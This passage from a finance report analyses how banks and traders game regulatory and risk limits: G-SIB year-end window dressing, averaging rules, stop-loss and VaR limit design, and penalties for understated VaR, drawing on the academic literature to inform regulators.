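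Torstensson and Welz did a similar calculation for 18 euro-area banks, comparing official scores with average scores over the first three quarters. The official scores were lower by an average of 4 points for all the banks and 7 points for the eight G-SIBs. The largest gap was 38 points. They had quarterly data only for euro-area banks, so they could not account for year-end cuts by banks elsewhere. If there were such cuts, worldwide totals during the year were larger than Torstensson and Welz assumed, and the gaps are somewhat overstated.

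A 7-point cut in a bank's score usually leaves its surcharge unchanged. If scores were spread evenly over a range 100 points wide, the cut would move only about 7% of banks into a lower range. Only banks near a threshold benefit, which makes it possible to test whether the surcharge causes the behaviour.

### Banks near a threshold and banks far from one

Earlier studies had mostly compared G-SIBs with other large banks. Garcia and colleagues in the EU, and Berry, Khan and Rezende in the United States, found that G-SIBs shrank more at year-end and that the difference grew after 2016, when the surcharges began to take effect. A Bundesbank discussion paper, *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, is also about G-SIBs. The comparison is problematic because G-SIBs do different business from other banks and face other rules, some of which arrived at about the same time.

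Bassi and colleagues instead compared G-SIBs with one another. A one-week repo agreed in the last four days of December is still on the balance sheet at the year-end, so it counts towards the bank's score, whereas most overnight repos agreed in those days have already ended. Banks close to a threshold cut their one-week repos but kept up their overnight ones, while banks further away kept up both. Customers' holidays can't easily explain this difference. But there were only three banks in each group, and the banks in a group could easily have something else in common.

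Naylor and colleagues could do much more, because the Basel Committee had collected confidential quarterly data on 70 large banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to mid-2022. The banks held about 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. For each bank and year, they measured how far derivatives at the year-end fell below their level one quarter earlier and one quarter later.
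2. They put 15 banks in a "just below" group, because these banks' scores had been within 40 points below a threshold in at least half of the years. The other 55 banks were above a threshold or far from one.
3. They compared how much each group's year-end falls changed after the surcharges began in 2016. The change among the 55 banks stands in for whatever else happened to year-end business over the same period.
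4. They adjusted for each bank's size, capital, type of business and country, and for whether a separate domestic surcharge mattered more to it than the G-SIB one.

Before 2016, both groups had year-end falls of about 5%. Afterwards the falls at the 55 banks changed little, while those in the "just below" group grew to more than 20% in 2019 and were still close to 15% in 2020 and 2021. After the adjustments, the rules accounted for an extra fall of 8 percentage points. The 15 banks held €351 trillion of derivatives, so this is about €28 trillion, which the researchers round to €30 trillion. A shorter version, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), gives the total year-end fall as just under €70 trillion, so the rules account for nearly half of it.

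Seasonal demand does not fit these results well, because it would have to start falling in 2016 and only at banks just below a threshold. The two groups did not differ significantly in any year from 2011 to 2015. Business also did not simply move from one group to the other, since the 55 banks did not start shrinking less at year-end. Banks whose domestic surcharge was higher than their G-SIB surcharge gained nothing from a lower G-SIB score, and they tended to shrink less.

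The individual scores also show a form of bunching. The researchers found that the sharpest year-end falls were concentrated among banks just below a threshold. Many of these banks left themselves some room, as expected when a bank's score depends partly on what other banks do. A supervisor would look for a similar pile-up in desk limit use, although there are too few G-SIBs for a formal density test to be very informative.

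### How firm is the €30 trillion?

The size of the estimate is less certain than its direction, partly because of how the researchers measured the fall. Their published formula adds the fourth-quarter drop to the rebound in the following first quarter, then divides the sum by the average of the third-quarter and first-quarter levels. If a bank's derivatives go from 100 to 90 and back to 100, the formula gives 20%, although the derivatives fell by only 10%. If the calculation followed this formula, the actual extra fall is 4 percentage points, or €14 trillion.

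Three of the four alternative measures do not double the fall in this way. One compares the year-end with the previous quarter and gives an extra fall of 6 points, or €21 trillion. Another compares it with the average of the year's first three quarters and gives an extra fall of 8 points. The shorter version's estimate of the effect, 3% to 5% of global activity (roughly €20 trillion to €30 trillion), is better supported than the single figure.

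The result also depends on which banks count as near a threshold.

| Banks counted as near | Extra year-end fall |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 points below | 12 points |
| Up to 40 points below (main result) | 8 points |
| From 25 below to 5 above | 8 points |
| Up to 25 on either side | 4 points (indistinguishable from zero) |
| From 20 below to 15 above | 0 points |

The effect disappears once the group includes many banks above a threshold. Naylor and colleagues suggest that these banks expect supervisors to use their discretion to move them back up if they slip just below. This is plausible because the rules make it harder for supervisors to lower a bank's surcharge than to raise it. However, the researchers chose the 40-point range after looking at the plot of year-end falls, so the main result is partly fitted to the pattern it is meant to test.

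Window dressing may also put a bank in the "just below" group. A bank that trims its derivatives every December to stay under 230 will publish scores just under 230, which could make the estimate too large. There would still be evidence that the rules matter, because a bank that shrank for an unrelated reason would be no more likely to land just below a threshold than anywhere else.

The repo result is weaker. Repo fell by 13 points more among banks near a threshold, but the difference was only marginally significant, and indistinguishable from zero when the researchers kept only larger banks. Without adjustments, year-end repos fell by 10% to 20% in both groups, and by more in the group with less to gain. The researchers suspect that quarterly data are too coarse for loans that change daily. Repo is also so easy to cut that banks far from a threshold may cut it too, and the leverage ratio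 gives EU banks a reason to do so every quarter. The repo evidence supports the leverage ratio as an explanation more clearly than the surcharge.

### Averaging over more days

If the problem is that a rule uses exposure on only one day, a regulator can require measurements on more days. The table uses the earlier example of a bank with €1,000 billion of exposure and a €100 billion cut that lasts five trading days. It assumes the bank reports once a year, as in the G-SIB exercise.

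| What the bank reports | Reported exposure after one five-day cut at year-end | Days of shrinking needed to report €900 billion | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end figure | €900 billion | 5 | €2 million |
| Average of four quarter-ends | €975 billion | 20 | €8 million |
| Average of twelve month-ends | €992 billion | 60 | €24 million |
| Average of all 250 trading days | €998 billion | 250 | €100 million |

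Quarter-end averages reduce the benefit of a single cut by three-quarters, but a bank can respond by cutting its exposure at every quarter-end. EU banks already do this with their repos because of the leverage ratio, so quarter-end averages would remove less of the distortion for them than the table suggests. With a daily average, the bank can report €900 billion only if its average exposure is €900 billion.

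The effect of an average depends on whether it determines the requirement or is only disclosed. In 2019 the Basel Committee asked banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar transactions as well as quarter-end figures, and the EU made large banks do so. The ECB figures show that some banks still reported much higher leverage ratios at quarter-end. But disclosure did give supervisors something to act on, and in December 2023 the ECB raised the leverage requirements of several banks, partly because their ratios varied so much around reporting dates.

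The comparison by Aldasoro and colleagues indicates that banks whose leverage ratio is calculated from averages withdraw less from repo at quarter-ends. The charts in Naylor and colleagues are consistent with this. Euro-area banks show striking year-end falls in both repos and derivatives. At US banks, which use daily averages for much of their leverage ratio, the striking falls are in derivatives, which the surcharge rules measure at year-end.

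Averages cost more to produce because a bank has to record each indicator more often and check the quality of the extra data. Supervisors also have more to review. Torstensson and Welz think the benefits are likely to outweigh these costs, especially if regulators ask for averages only where banks can easily change the figure. For the end-2022 exercise, the Basel Committee required banks to report quarter-end averages for the ten indicators it considered most vulnerable, with month-end averages optional.

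Regulators could also save money by requiring averages only from G-SIBs. Torstensson and Welz advise against this, because a bank just under the G-SIB threshold would have another reason to stay below it. Exempting smaller banks altogether is less risky, since few of them are near a surcharge. Banks currently take part in the exercise once their exposure exceeds €200 billion. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculates that raising the threshold to €350 billion would cut the additional reporting pool by 60%.

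A bank's customers may also be worse off under daily averaging. Risk.net's *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* suggests that the change could calm repo markets at year-end but reduce banks' capacity to lend. The bank in the example can now lend €200 billion for most of the year and report €100 billion. Under a daily average, it would have to raise capital, accept a lower ratio, or lend less all year. Lending less would make repo harder to get on ordinary days, but the bank's capital would then match its usual size.

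### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The Basel Committee proposed averaging the G-SIB indicators in March 2024. It asked for views on using averages of quarter-end, month-end or daily values and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International. It published its final amendments on window dressing on October 16, 2026, along with a new consultation on the rest of the scoring method. The Committee's decisions have no legal force, so the amendments will bind banks only once their own authorities adopt them.

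In 2023, the Federal Reserve proposed using daily averages for nine indicators in the US version of the surcharge. Its March 2026 proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), would use average values for certain indicators that banks now measure on a single date each year (Federal Register, 2026). It would also reduce the "cliff effects", the jumps in the surcharge at each threshold.

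Smaller jumps in the surcharge change who gains from window dressing. Under the international schedule, a bank with €600 billion of risk-weighted assets saves €3 billion of capital if it scores 229 instead of 230, and nothing if it scores 279 instead of 280. If the surcharge rose evenly by 0.5% of risk-weighted assets for every 100 points, each point would add €30 million to the bank's required capital, whatever its score. The five-point cut in the earlier example would save about €150 million instead of €3 billion. But every G-SIB would have this smaller incentive to shrink at year-end, so a smoother schedule still needs scores based on averages.

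The US changes were not yet final at the start of December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected to complete the surcharge framework shortly. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that she expects a vote by the end of the year on the wider capital rules, which also cover market-risk models.

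## Setting stop-loss limits without inviting larger bets

Individual traders also face a reporting date at the end of the year, because their bonuses usually depend on the year's profit. A trader who is far behind in December gains nothing from a small profit but could still gain from a large one. Banks and hedge funds try to contain losses with a stop-loss limit, a cumulative loss at which a trader must cut or close positions, or loses the right to trade. Unlike VaR, which estimates what a desk might lose, a stop-loss limit is based on losses already made. It can deter a losing trader from gambling only if the trader still has something to lose.

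### A trader $2 million from the stop

Suppose a trader is down $8 million with one trade left before the end of the year. The stop-loss limit is a $10 million loss, and the trader earns 10% of any profit for the year. The trader can choose between two bets, each with even odds. The safe bet wins or loses $1 million. The risky bet wins $14 million or loses $16 million, and the loss would come in a single price jump, before the bank could close the position.

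| Outcome | Result for the year | Bonus | Keeps the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet wins | −$7 million | None | Yes |
| Safe bet loses | −$9 million | None | Yes |
| Risky bet wins | +$6 million | $0.6 million | Yes |
| Risky bet loses | −$24 million | None | No |

Let *V* be what keeping the job is worth to the trader, compared with the next best option. The safe bet leaves the trader with *V* either way. The risky bet is worth, on average,

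½ × ($0.6 million + *V*)

This is more than *V* whenever *V* is below $0.6 million. The bank loses an average of $1 million on the risky bet and also pays an average bonus of $0.3 million.

The stop does some good even here. If the trader kept the job regardless of the outcome, the risky bet would be worth *V* plus $0.3 million, and the trader would take it no matter how valuable the job was.

The stop would do much more good if losses built up gradually. Suppose the trader aims for the same $14 million through a position whose price moves smoothly and is as likely to rise as to fall, and the bank closes it the moment the total loss reaches $10 million. The chance of gaining $14 million before losing another $2 million is 2 in 16, or 1 in 8. The gamble then appeals only if *V* is below about $86,000. So a trader who wants to gamble near a stop has a reason to look for positions whose price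 can jump, such as a large holding in a company about to announce its results.

The trader could also keep the recorded loss below the stop-loss limit by pricing a position a few million too high. The limit therefore needs the same outside check on prices that uncovered nearly half of National Australia Bank's loss.

### When keeping the job matters more

If *V* is $5 million, the risky bet is worth $2.8 million to the trader and the safe one is worth $5 million. A trader with a long career at stake should also cut risk before reaching the stop. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (Nielsen, 2013) calculates how much to cut for a trader who wants to maximize the long-run growth rate of capital.

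Suppose this trader would invest a whole $100 million fund in shares if there were no stop. With a permanent stop at $90 million, the best policy is to treat the $10 million above the stop as the whole fund and invest only that. If the fund falls to $95 million, the trader should hold $5 million of shares, and at $91 million only $1 million. This policy avoids the stop, but a fund with so little at risk earns very little. Nielsen calls the range just above the stop a "dead zone", in which a portfolio can become virtually stuck.

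Many funds write a version of this policy into their rules. Nielsen, who worked at the hedge fund manager GLG Partners, describes a fund with a one-day 95% VaR limit of 3% of its value. A 5% loss for the month triggers a soft stop, which cuts the VaR limit to 1%, and a 10% loss triggers a hard stop, which cuts it to zero until the month ends. Hired traders who manage a small part of a fund typically also have a terminal stop, which means they lose their jobs if their loss for the year reaches about 25%. According to Nielsen, most traders stay well below their VaR limits because of their stops, which may be another reason bank desks use so little of their limits.

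The soft stop greatly reduces the chance of hitting the hard stop. A fund that is down 5% and uses its whole VaR limit for the next ten trading days has about a 39% chance of losing another 5% and hitting the hard stop if the limit is 3%, but only about a 1% chance if the limit is 1%. These figures assume that returns are normally distributed with an average of zero and that prices move smoothly. The lower limit also cuts the fund's chance of winning back the first 5% in those ten days from about 39% to about 1%.

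If the stop resets each month, a trader who hits it loses at most the rest of the month's trading, so it makes sense to take more risk than under a permanent stop, and to take more as the reset approaches. In the last moments of the month, a trader whose fund is still above the stop should invest as if there were no stop. For the fund at $91 million, that means holding close to $91 million of shares instead of $1 million. This is safe in Nielsen's model because prices never jump, so the fund has no time left to fall to $90 million. In a real market, a sudden 2% drop would take it to $89.2 million. Nielsen names the absence of jumps as the model's main limitation.

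Drechsler's *Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks* (2010) models a hedge fund manager who may either raise or cut risk after losses. The manager earns a share of any profit that lifts the fund above its high-water mark, its highest previous value, and loses the job if the fund falls a set distance below it. After losses, the manager has a reason to take more risk, because the next performance fee is further away, and a reason to take less, because dismissal is closer. Managers cut risk sharply if their outside options are poor, if the dismissal point is close to the high-water mark, or if they earn high fixed fees by staying. Otherwise they raise it. They also gamble more when losses lead investors to withdraw money faster.

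In this model, a tight stop encourages more caution than a loose one. But while a manager who can take any amount of risk never chooses to quit, one under a binding position limit may quit after losses, and will quit sooner if the limit is tighter or the outside offer is better.

### How a VaR limit can make the worst losses larger

A VaR limit would block the risky bet in the example, because that bet loses $16 million half of the time. But the limit also affects which other bets people choose, even if they bear every loss themselves. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies a risk-averse investor who must keep final wealth above a floor with a set probability, such as 99%. The investor can buy insurance against any outcome, but insurance against a crash costs the most relative to the crash's probability. So the cheapest way to meet the limit is to insure against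 moderate losses and leave the worst 1% of outcomes uninsured. Paying for this insurance leaves the investor with less money in the other outcomes, including the worst 1%.

In a simple example, an investor has $100 million, interest rates are zero, and only three outcomes are possible. The investor minds a given percentage loss equally at any level of wealth. Without a limit, the investor spends 80% of the money on claims that pay in the good outcome, 19% on claims that pay in the bad one, and 1% on claims that pay in the worst. The limits use a floor of $95 million.

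| Outcome | Probability | Price today of $1 paid only then | Wealth with no limit | Wealth with a 99% VaR limit | Wealth with a limit on expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 73.75 cents | $108.5 million | $103.7 million | $103.1 million |
| Bad | 19% | 23.75 cents | $80.0 million | $95.0 million | $95.0 million |
| Worst | 1% | 2.5 cents | $40.0 million | $38.2 million | $55.0 million |

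Under the VaR limit, the investor pays $22.6 million to guarantee $95 million in the bad outcome and splits the other $77.4 million between the good and worst outcomes in the original ratio of 80 to 1. VaR falls from $20 million to $5 million, but the worst loss grows from $60 million to $61.8 million.

The last column uses the alternative Basak and Shapiro propose, which limits the size of shortfalls below the floor instead of their frequency. Here, insuring against every remaining shortfall must cost no more than $1 million at today's prices. The investor then has to keep $55 million in the worst outcome and gives up only another $0.6 million in the good one.

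Basak and Shapiro also found that the limit can lead to something close to gambling. If markets have fallen far enough partway through the period to leave the investor on the border between insured and uninsured outcomes, the investor holds more shares than someone with no limit would. A rise in prices could still lift the portfolio back to the floor, and there is no extra penalty under the rule for a larger shortfall. The investor has no bonus and no limited liability, so this behaviour comes from the limit alone.

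### Traders who do not care how large a disaster is

Basak and Shapiro's investor still dislikes larger losses. But a trader whose worst punishment is losing the job and perhaps a reputation may see a loss of $10 billion as little worse than one of $100 million. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, proved that neither a VaR limit nor an expected shortfall limit restrains such a trader, who can still get as close as desired to the satisfaction available with no limit. Unlike a trader who exploits a model's errors, this one can do so even if the bank measures every risk correctly.

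The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The trader's distress grows more slowly than the loss. For large losses, it is less than *c* × loss^*η*, where *c* is a constant and *η* is less than 1. Limited liability satisfies this easily, because distress stops growing altogether.
- The trader can buy or sell any payoff, in any amount, without moving its price.
- Insurance gets more expensive relative to its probability as the outcome gets worse, with no upper bound. This holds in the Black–Scholes model, the standard model of option prices, as long as shares have a different expected return from cash.
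- The limit applies once, to the final result.

The trader chooses a payoff with only two outcomes, a gain *G* and a disaster that has probability *a* and costs *D*. The bank limits expected shortfall over the worst share *p* of outcomes to *R*. The argument then has four steps:

1. Make the disaster rarer than *p*. The worst share *p* of outcomes then contains the disaster and some of the gains, and the gains partly offset the disaster in the average. Expected shortfall equals *R* exactly when *D* = (*pR* + (*p* − *a*)*G*) ÷ *a*.
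2. Check the cost. Promising to pay *D* in the disaster is like selling insurance, so the trader receives money for it today. As *a* shrinks, the average payout *aD* approaches *p*(*R* + *G*), but the price per dollar of average payout rises without bound. For a small enough *a*, the receipts pay for the gain *G*, whatever the trader's budget.
3. Check the trader's distress. On average it is less than *a* × *c* × *D*^*η*. This shrinks to zero along with *a*, because *D* grows only in proportion to 1/*a* and the power *η* is below 1.
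4. The trader is therefore left with almost the full satisfaction of gaining *G* for certain. Since *G* can be any amount, the limit has no effect on what the trader can achieve.

A VaR limit is even easier to get around, as the contract that lost $20 million on 1 day in 200 showed.

The table gives some sizes for a gain of $1 million and a limit of $2.5 million on expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. In the last column, losses are in millions of dollars, and outcomes with no loss count as zero.

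| Chance of disaster | Loss in the disaster | Expected shortfall | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $86.5 million | $2.5 million | 7.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $874 million | $2.5 million | 76 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $8.7 billion | $2.5 million | 765 |

Taken literally, the theorem depends on bets that nobody could make. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2020) derives the exact condition under which the limit fails in a market where every payoff has a price. For a 2.5% tail, the limit fails only if betting on some outcomes costs at least 40 times the expected payoff. In a Black–Scholes market with a typical reward for risk (an expected excess return of 0.4 standard deviations a year), such outcomes have a combined probability of about 2 × 10⁻²¹ over one year.

 

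Anyone who sells insurance against a crash gets far better terms at real option prices. Armstrong and Brigo took the buying and selling prices of S&P 500 index options on five days in February 2014, all expiring that March. For each day, they searched for a portfolio that cost nothing, had no measured expected shortfall and could still make money. A trader could multiply such a portfolio without using up any of the limit. They tried two models of how the index might move. Under both, such portfolios existed every day when expected shortfall was measured over the worst 1% of outcomes (a 1% tail), and therefore also for the 2.5% tail that regulators use. The smallest tail at which they appeared ranged from 0.39% to less than 0.01%, depending heavily on the model. The test assumes that prices stay the same however much the trader sells, which would not happen in a real market.

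The same paper shows that the danger depends on which assets the trader may hold. If all returns are normally distributed, as they roughly are for plain shares over short periods, a 1% expected shortfall limit fails only if an investment's expected excess return is more than 2.665 times its standard deviation, which is unrealistic over a year or less.

Armstrong and Brigo propose a limit that gives large losses more than proportional weight, such as a cap on the average squared loss. If the desk with ordinary shares used its whole $2.5 million expected shortfall limit, its average squared loss would be about 0.57, compared with 7.5 or more for the bets in the table. Doubling a position doubles its expected shortfall but quadruples its average squared loss, so a growing position uses up this kind of limit faster. But like expected shortfall, average squared loss leaves out any disaster with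 zero probability in the model.

### Limits that apply every day

Banks recalculate VaR at least daily, so a limit that applies only to the final result is unrealistic. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, therefore let the limit apply at every moment. At each point, the risk manager calculates VaR as if the trader will hold the current position for a short window of *t* years. Ignoring interest, a holding of size *S* has a 99% VaR of

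*S* × (2.33 × volatility × √*t* − expected return × *t*)

If the bracket is positive, a larger holding always has a larger VaR, so the limit caps the size of the holding. This cap restrains even a trader who doesn't care about extreme losses. To create the two-outcome payoff by trading shares, the trader would need enormous positions whenever the price was near the dividing line shortly before the end, and the cap rules those out.

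The bracket is positive if the expected return divided by volatility is below 2.33 ÷ √*t*. For a one-day window, this threshold is about 37 on an annual basis, far above what any ordinary investment offers. The size of the limit affects how large a position the trader can take, but not whether the condition holds.

The trader still gambles within the cap. Armstrong and colleagues find that when shares offer no expected return above cash, this trader's best policy is to hold the largest permitted position while the total result is below a threshold, and no position once it is above. The threshold is a small gain that shrinks to zero by the end of the period. A trader with losses therefore always bets the maximum, so a looser limit leads to a larger bet.

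Daily limits fail again if the trader can buy and sell derivatives freely. The trader starts with a payoff that comfortably meets the limit and has two outcomes, a small gain or a rare disaster. If the market moves towards the disaster and measured risk approaches the limit, the trader swaps the payoff for one with a rarer and larger disaster. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a finite number of these swaps can keep the trader within the limit at every moment. A stop-loss limit would not help much either, because the desk would show steady small gains until it suffered a loss many times larger than the stop-loss limit.

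### What traders do after losses

These models show what a trader with given preferences would do, so it matters how real traders behave. Coval and Shumway (2005), in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, studied professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange. Traders who lost money in the morning regularly took above-average risk in the afternoon. This supports the idea that people gamble to break even by a deadline, even an arbitrary one like the end of the day. But these traders were risking their own money rather than an employer's, and the study did not test what happens near a stop-loss limit.

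*The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (Gadgil and Andrews, 2024) compares the volatility of hedge funds' monthly returns in the first and second halves of each year. It uses confidential filings from large US funds, covering 10,274 fund-years (one fund in one year) from 2013 to 2022. Funds below their high-water marks at the end of June raised volatility by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more than other funds (the paper gives both figures). This is a real but small increase, since typical volatility was 4% a month.

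The best performers also raised volatility, though less than the worst, so gambling after losses does not explain the whole pattern. Among the worst performers, volatility rose more if investors could withdraw quickly, which fits Drechsler's prediction. Funds that borrowed raised volatility less when they were below their high-water marks, perhaps because lenders watched them or made them cut positions. This is the study's closest evidence on stop-loss limits, but it has no data on lenders' actual limits. Falling below a high-water mark also differs from hitting a stop-loss limit because the fund loses performance fees but can keep trading.

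Monthly volatility is also a poor measure of the bets that worried Armstrong and Brigo. A fund that sells insurance against a rare crash can have lower volatility than its peers for years. The study therefore cannot rule out that some struggling funds took more extreme risk while their volatility fell.

None of this evidence compares the same traders with and without a stop. A bank could learn more from its own records by checking whether a desk's risk rises or falls as its losses approach the stop, and whether risk jumps just before a reset. If many desks report losses just short of the stop, they may be showing restraint or misreporting, as with desks clustered just below a VaR limit. Repricing their positions would help distinguish the two.

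### Choosing the terms of a stop

A bank can remove much of the temptation by cutting risk limits gradually as losses grow. In the first example, it could cap the possible loss on any new trade at half the remaining room before the stop. The trader could risk $5 million at the start of the year but only $1 million after losing $8 million, which allows the safe bet and rules out the risky one. A smooth schedule is better than one or two large steps, because each step is a threshold that a trader might gamble or misreport to avoid. The drawback is that good traders recover slowly and some leave, as Drechsler's model predicts. Losing a trader may still cost the bank less than a bet that loses $1 million on average.

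Stops should not reset on a date that traders know in advance. One alternative is to measure losses from the highest value the portfolio has reached, so that there is no date when extra risk has little consequence for the trader. Managers can then restore a trader's limits in stages after a review.

Pay is harder to design, because deducting a trader's past losses from later profits can make gambling more attractive. Suppose the trader in the example expects to make $10 million next year and cares only about the two years' bonuses. If the bank ignores this year's loss when it sets next year's bonus, the safe bet leads to a $1 million bonus next year, while the risky bet is worth an average of $0.8 million over the two years. If the bank deducts the loss from next year's profit, the risky bet is still worth $0.8 million, but the safe one is worth only $0.2 million. A bank that carries losses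 forward therefore needs tighter limits on traders with large losses.

Deferred pay can discourage larger bets. Suppose the job is worth $0.3 million to the trader, who would take the risky bet without deferred pay. If the bank also holds $0.5 million of past bonuses and cancels them when the trader hits the stop, the safe bet is worth $0.8 million and the risky one $0.7 million. Deferred pay has little effect on new traders, who have no past bonuses to lose, and it gives everyone else a stronger reason to hide a loss. The hedge fund evidence is also mixed. Gadgil and Andrews found a weaker link between poor performance and risk-taking where managers had their own money in the fund. When performance was measured relative to other funds, however, the link was weaker mainly because successful managers took more risk, not because struggling ones took less.

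Desks that trade options also need a separate limit on extreme losses. Armstrong and colleagues suggest basing it on stress scenarios or on a measure that penalises large losses heavily. A cap of $10 million on the loss in any scenario would block every bet in the table of disasters, because making a disaster rarer does not make its loss smaller. The risk department has to choose the scenarios and change them without warning. Otherwise, a trader can structure a bet so that the disaster falls in a scenario nobody tests. The department should also cap the number of contracts a desk can sell when the possible loss has no limit, as with many options that a desk sells.

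## Designing penalties and backstops so that understatement does not pay

A stop-loss limit deters only a trader who still has something to lose, and penalties for understating VaR work the same way. What a bank mostly stands to lose is a lower capital multiplier. In the example of the $100 million of shares, an honest bank needs $22.1 million of capital at a multiplier of 3. A bank that understates its VaR by a share *u* needs just as much once its multiplier reaches

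3 ÷ (1 − *u*)

A capital multiplier of 3.75, the Basel figure for eight exceptions, offsets a 20% understatement, and the maximum multiplier of 4 offsets one of 25%. A bank that understates by more than 25% therefore needs less capital than an honest one even after the full penalty, unless its supervisor withdraws approval for the model.

| Understatement | Exceptions expected in a year | Multiplier | Capital before the penalty | Capital after the penalty |
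|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 or 3 | 3.00 | $22.1 million | $22.1 million |
| 10% | 4 or 5 | 3.00 or 3.40 | $19.9 million | $19.9 million or $22.5 million |
| 20% | 8 | 3.75 | $17.7 million | $22.1 million |
| 30% | 13 | 4.00 | $15.5 million | $20.6 million |
| 50% | 31 | 4.00 | $11.1 million | $14.7 million |

The table uses the expected number of exceptions, but the actual number varies. If returns are normal and days are independent, a bank that understates by 20% all year has an average multiplier of 3.67. An honest bank averages 3.05, because it sometimes has five or more exceptions by chance. The understating bank still holds about 4% less capital than the honest one, in addition to the capital it saved before the penalty.

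### The saving comes before the penalty

Suppose the bank understates its risk by 20% for one quarter and then reports honestly. It saves $4.4 million of capital for that quarter. The extra exceptions stay in the next four quarterly counts and raise the multiplier by an average of about 0.12, after accounting for the good chance that the bank stays in the green zone. Over those four quarters, the total cost is equivalent to holding about $3.7 million of extra capital for one quarter. So a brief understatement is slightly profitable even if capital costs the same in every quarter.

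Understatement pays much more if capital is expensive at the start, which is when Begley and colleagues found most of the extra exceptions. If capital costs twice as much in the first quarter as it does later, the saving is worth about 2.4 times the expected penalty. To cancel that gain, supervisors would have to make every increase in the multiplier 2.4 times as large, which would raise the multiplier to 4.8 after eight exceptions. An honest bank would then hold about 4% more capital on average because of bad luck, compared with less than 2% now. It would also face the largest increases just after a market shock, when it could least afford them.

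Penalizing a bank by raising its multiplier also makes each further dollar of understatement more valuable. At a multiplier of 3, understating VaR by 20% saves $4.4 million, but at 3.75 it saves $5.5 million. A fixed charge for each exception would avoid this, since the bank could not shrink it by reporting a lower VaR.

The newer Basel rules have the same break-even point. According to the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the multiplier is 1.5 for up to four exceptions, 1.88 for eight and 2 for ten or more. A bank that understates its risk by 20% breaks even at eight exceptions, since 1.88 × 0.8 is almost exactly 1.5. The maximum increase is still one-third. The Committee halved both the starting multiplier and the increases, so the balance between the penalty and the saving from understatement is unchanged. Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, argues that halving the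 increases weakened the incentive to report truthfully, but an understatement also saves half as much per dollar of measured risk.

The penalties can look trivial in money terms. JPMorgan's sixth exception, in the second quarter of 2025, came with a $4.1 billion rise in its market-risk-weighted assets, according to *Model risk*, a topic page at Risk.net. At the basic 8% requirement, that is about $330 million of capital. If capital costs 10% a year more than other funding, that adds about $33 million a year to the bank's costs. The Risk.net article *Last orders at the VAR* reports that BNP Paribas reached eight exceptions and a multiplier of 3.75 after the market swings of late 2018, and that the VaR-based charge made up less than 10% of market-risk capital charges at the largest US banks. However, a small charge also leaves a bank less to gain from a low VaR, so these sums alone do not show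 that the penalty is too weak.

### What it takes to make honesty the better choice

Sizova's model gives a general condition for truthful reporting. A bank knows the chance *ω* that its investment will fail, but the regulator sees only what the bank reports. The report determines the capital *K* that the bank must hold and the penalty *T* that it pays if the investment fails. For a bank that cares only about averages, the payoff is

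1 − *K* − *ωT*

A lower report reduces *K* for certain but raises the penalty *T*, which the bank pays only if it fails, with probability *ω*. The bank does better to report honestly if *ω* times the extra penalty is at least as large as the saving. If the chance of failure is 5% and a lower report saves $1 million, the penalty has to rise by at least $20 million. The heaviest penalties should therefore fall on banks that reported very little risk and then failed.

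A regulator cannot take more from a bank than the bank has, which limits how large penalties can be. In Sizova's solution, all banks above some level of risk hold the same capital and face the same penalty. The regulator can then no longer tell the riskiest banks apart, but those banks gain nothing by understating their risk within that range.

Supervisors can also check banks' reports before anything fails. *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation* (Prescott, 2004) studies a regulator who can pay for an audit that reveals a bank's true risk. The regulator only needs to audit often enough that the expected fine at least equals the saving from a low report. If a low report saves $4.4 million of capital, worth $440,000 at 10% a year, and the fine is $2 million, a 22% chance of an audit is enough. A report that saves twice as much needs a 44% chance, and a bank that reports the highest possible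 risk needs no audit. Audits therefore deter misreporting better when they focus on banks that report low risk rather than on those with alarming figures.

This calculation assumes that an audit reveals the true risk, which it may not. As with the four methods for one share portfolio, an auditor may find only that the bank chose the lowest of several defensible figures. Colliard (2019), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, considers banks that choose their models because they give low figures. Since audits are expensive, the supervisor does better to make capital requirements less sensitive to reported risk. If a 20% lower VaR reduced required capital by only 10%, the bank would save $2.2 million, and an 11% chance of an audit would be enough to deter understatement, but capital would also respond less to real differences in risk. Colliard adds that a national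 supervisor who thinks the international requirements are too strict may knowingly tolerate optimistic models.

Cuoco and Liu (2006) are more favourable to the Basel approach in *An Analysis of VaR-Based Capital Requirements*. They model a bank that repeatedly chooses both its portfolio and the VaR it reports, knowing that exceptions will raise its capital requirement later. They find that the rules can be very effective at reducing risk and at getting the bank to reveal it. Their result differs from the one-quarter example largely because of what the bank expects. A bank that has a stable attitude to risk and plans to keep trading for years has good reason to keep its future multiplier low, far more than a bank that may not survive until the next count of exceptions.

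*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2019) argues that more monitoring is not always better. In the paper, a bank can build several models and show the regulator only some of them. A regulator who monitors closely will find the others, but a bank that expects this may never build them, and then neither side learns what they would have shown. Close monitoring is worthwhile if the bank's own benefit from better information is very large, because it will build the models anyway, or very small, because there is little information to lose. In between, lighter monitoring can leave the regulator better off. The earlier advice to ask for the old and new models side by side carries a similar risk, because a bank that always has to hand over an unflattering second estimate may stop making one.

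### Do the existing penalties change what banks do?

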